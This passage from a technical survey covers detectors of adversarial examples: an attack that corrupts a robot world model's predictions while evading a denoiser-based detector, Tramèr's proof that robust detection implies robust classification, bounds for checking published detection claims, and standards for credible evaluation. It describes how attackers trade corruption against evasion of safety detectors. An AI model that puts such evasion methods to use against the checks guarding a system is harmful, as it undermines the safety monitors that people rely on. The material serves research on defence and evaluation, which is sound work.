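*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, June 2026) reports a case in which evasion was difficult. The paper studies world models, which predict a short future from a robot's camera image for a planner or safety check to use. The attack slightly alters the camera image to corrupt the predicted future. The detector applies the model's own denoiser to the prediction and flags the prediction if the denoiser would change it a lot. The size of that change is the detector's score, and it is a form of manifold distance.

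They measured corruption as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack. Over four tasks, as the attacker put more weight on evasion, the averages were:

| Corruption | Share of original effect | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.279 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.241 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 0.156 | 56% | 0.31 |
| 0.064 | 23% | 0.06 |

Chen, Ji and Guo conclude that an attacker can't evade the detector without giving up the corruption. The bottom row of the table supports this, since evasion there removed most of the attack's effect. But the AUROC in that row is 0.06, and an attacker only needs to lower it to 0.5, where the detector does no better than chance. The table implies that the attack would then keep between 56% and 86% of its effect.

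Evading the detector is harder here than in the July study because the detector's score measures nearly the same thing as the harm the attacker wants to cause. The attacker tries to move the prediction away from a natural future, and the detector measures how unnatural the prediction is. An attacker who only needs to change a classifier's label can often do so while looking normal.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

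Testing a detector against one informed attacker leaves open whether a better one would succeed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Florian Tramèr offers a way to judge a claim without attacking the detector at all. Call a detector robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier does the following:

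1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and, if the detector accepts, outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right by assumption. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$, but

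$$\|x'-x\| \leq \|x'-\hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x}-x\| \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the detector gives $x'$ the right label too. The classifier is therefore correct everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector is robust on 75% of clean inputs at distance $\varepsilon$, the classifier is robust on at least 75% at half that distance, and its accuracy on clean inputs is no lower than the detector's.

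A one-dimensional example shows this. Class A has one clean input at 0, and class B has one at 10. A detector labels everything below 1 as A and everything above 9 as B, and rejects the rest. No move of 6 or less takes either clean input into the other class's accepted region, so the detector is robust at distance 6. If an attacker moves the input at 0 to 3, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 6. The only accepted inputs in that range are those below 1, so the classifier outputs A. If the attacker moves the input to 4.5 instead, the classifier searches from 1.5 to 7.5, finds no accepted inputs, and guesses.

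Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

### The converse is a boundary detector

The reduction also works in the other direction, turning a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector is the half-threshold boundary detector described earlier, which rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. It never accepts two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other with different labels. If the classifier is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ around an input $x$, the detector accepts $x$ with the right label, so it rejects every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier labels wrongly.

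On the line, a classifier that switches from A to B at 5 is robust at distance 3. The detector built from it rejects inputs between 2 and 8. To get an input from class A accepted as B, an attacker would have to move it from 0 past 8, which is farther than 6.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also describes this detector as rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. Any manifold detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ can be converted into a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$, and that classifier can be converted into a boundary detector robust at $\varepsilon$. In principle, a boundary detector can therefore match the manifold detector's robustness, although it may reject more clean inputs. Both conversions need a search that may be too slow to run.

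### Checking a detection claim

Most papers report error rates instead of robustness in Tramèr's sense, so he uses the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy} \geq 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{classifier's error rate}).$$

One CIFAR-10 detector, for instance, reportedly flags at most 20% of clean images and misses at most 19% of attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, on a classifier with a 5% error rate. If those figures were right, the reduction would imply that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

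He applied the check to 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers more robust than any then known. They include several detectors from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
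| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The figures in the right-hand column date from 2021 and 2022, so anyone repeating the check needs current ones. A value above the best classifier's doesn't prove an error, because the detector could contain a breakthrough in robust classification that its designers overlooked. Tramèr considers a weak evaluation more likely, since most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. The results may be accurate for those attacks, and the conflict arises only if they are treated as measures of worst-case robustness.

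Some robustness claims fail a simpler check, which compares the allowed perturbation with the distance between classes. One MNIST detector was reported to be robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change can often replace a 3 with a real 8.

The November verifier passes the test. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 5.6% of clean images and missed 57.2% of PGD attacks, and the classifier's error rate was 7.0%. These rates give a bound of about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, far below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at 4/255.

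The proven lower bounds on robustness from certified defences closely match the factor of two. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255. At double those distances, the classifier was robust on 33% at 8/255 and the detector on 32% at 16/255.

### The objection about computing cost

The search in step 2 is easy on a line, but for a deep network it is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody can solve reliably, so the reduction doesn't produce a usable classifier. Detection may therefore still be much easier than robust classification in practice, because an efficient robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to run.

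Tramèr concedes that he can't rule this out, and that researchers have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification is possible but computationally hard. But he argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make image classifiers more robust, whereas there is evidence that they lack training data. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. The reduction needs no extra data, and it uses unlimited computation only after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

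That last step looks less secure after *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs tasks in which a defender who computes further after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defender with the same training budget who publishes a fixed model. These tasks are artificial and generative, meaning that one input can have many valid answers. For classification, the paper proves that every learnable task has either an attack that defeats all defenders with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands all attackers at a similar disadvantage. Neither result settles whether detecting altered photographs takes less computation than classifying them.

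Palumbo and colleagues use the inefficient construction as a guide to a practical method. They combine rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled, possibly altered test inputs before choosing the final classifier. In theory, under the same assumption about the data, the combination tolerates perturbations three times as large as transduction alone does. An efficient method based on this idea reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. These results are consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which concerns a detector that is fixed before the test inputs arrive, but they suggest that rejection can help more when the defender can also adapt.

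### What a credible evaluation reports

A credible evaluation attacks every detector, including the baselines, through its own score and reports how often the attacks succeed. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 successful examples for each test, checked that every one was within the budget, and reported attack success rates of 96.4% to nearly 100%. Without such figures, a high detection rate may only mean that the attack was poor. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout score left 60% of the examples detected, which could have made the detector look fairly robust, but a better attack succeeded 98% of the time.

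The evaluation should also include attacks and norms that the designer didn't train on, since the verifier failed badly under $\ell_2$ attacks. It should use more than one dataset as well. Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on MNIST, where kernel density was among the most effective detectors they tested but was useless on CIFAR-10.

They ask for the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because accuracy alone can hide many false alarms. Lowering the FPR from 5% to 1% cut the verifier's TPR against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 38.8% to 21.5%. The threshold must be set on clean inputs that were not used to fit the detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, one version of the Mahalanobis detector seemed to resist informed attackers when its designer set the threshold on the fitting data, but its FPR on new clean images was 77%.

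Robust accuracy with detection allows a direct comparison with classifiers at half the distance, but it counts the rejection of even the tiniest change as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore propose an error rate that also counts rejections of changes up to $\alpha\varepsilon$ as errors, plotted as a curve for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the curve gives Tramèr's measure, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gives the ordinary robust error of a classifier that may not reject. If the loss for a rejection falls linearly from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the full budget, the total loss is the average height of the curve. A detector whose error rises linearly from 20% at $\alpha = 0$ to 60% at $\alpha = 1$ would have a total loss of 40%, twice its error under Tramèr's measure.

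Finally, other researchers need a detector's code to test it. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors they examined, even after contacting the designers, so they had to rebuild those seven before testing them.
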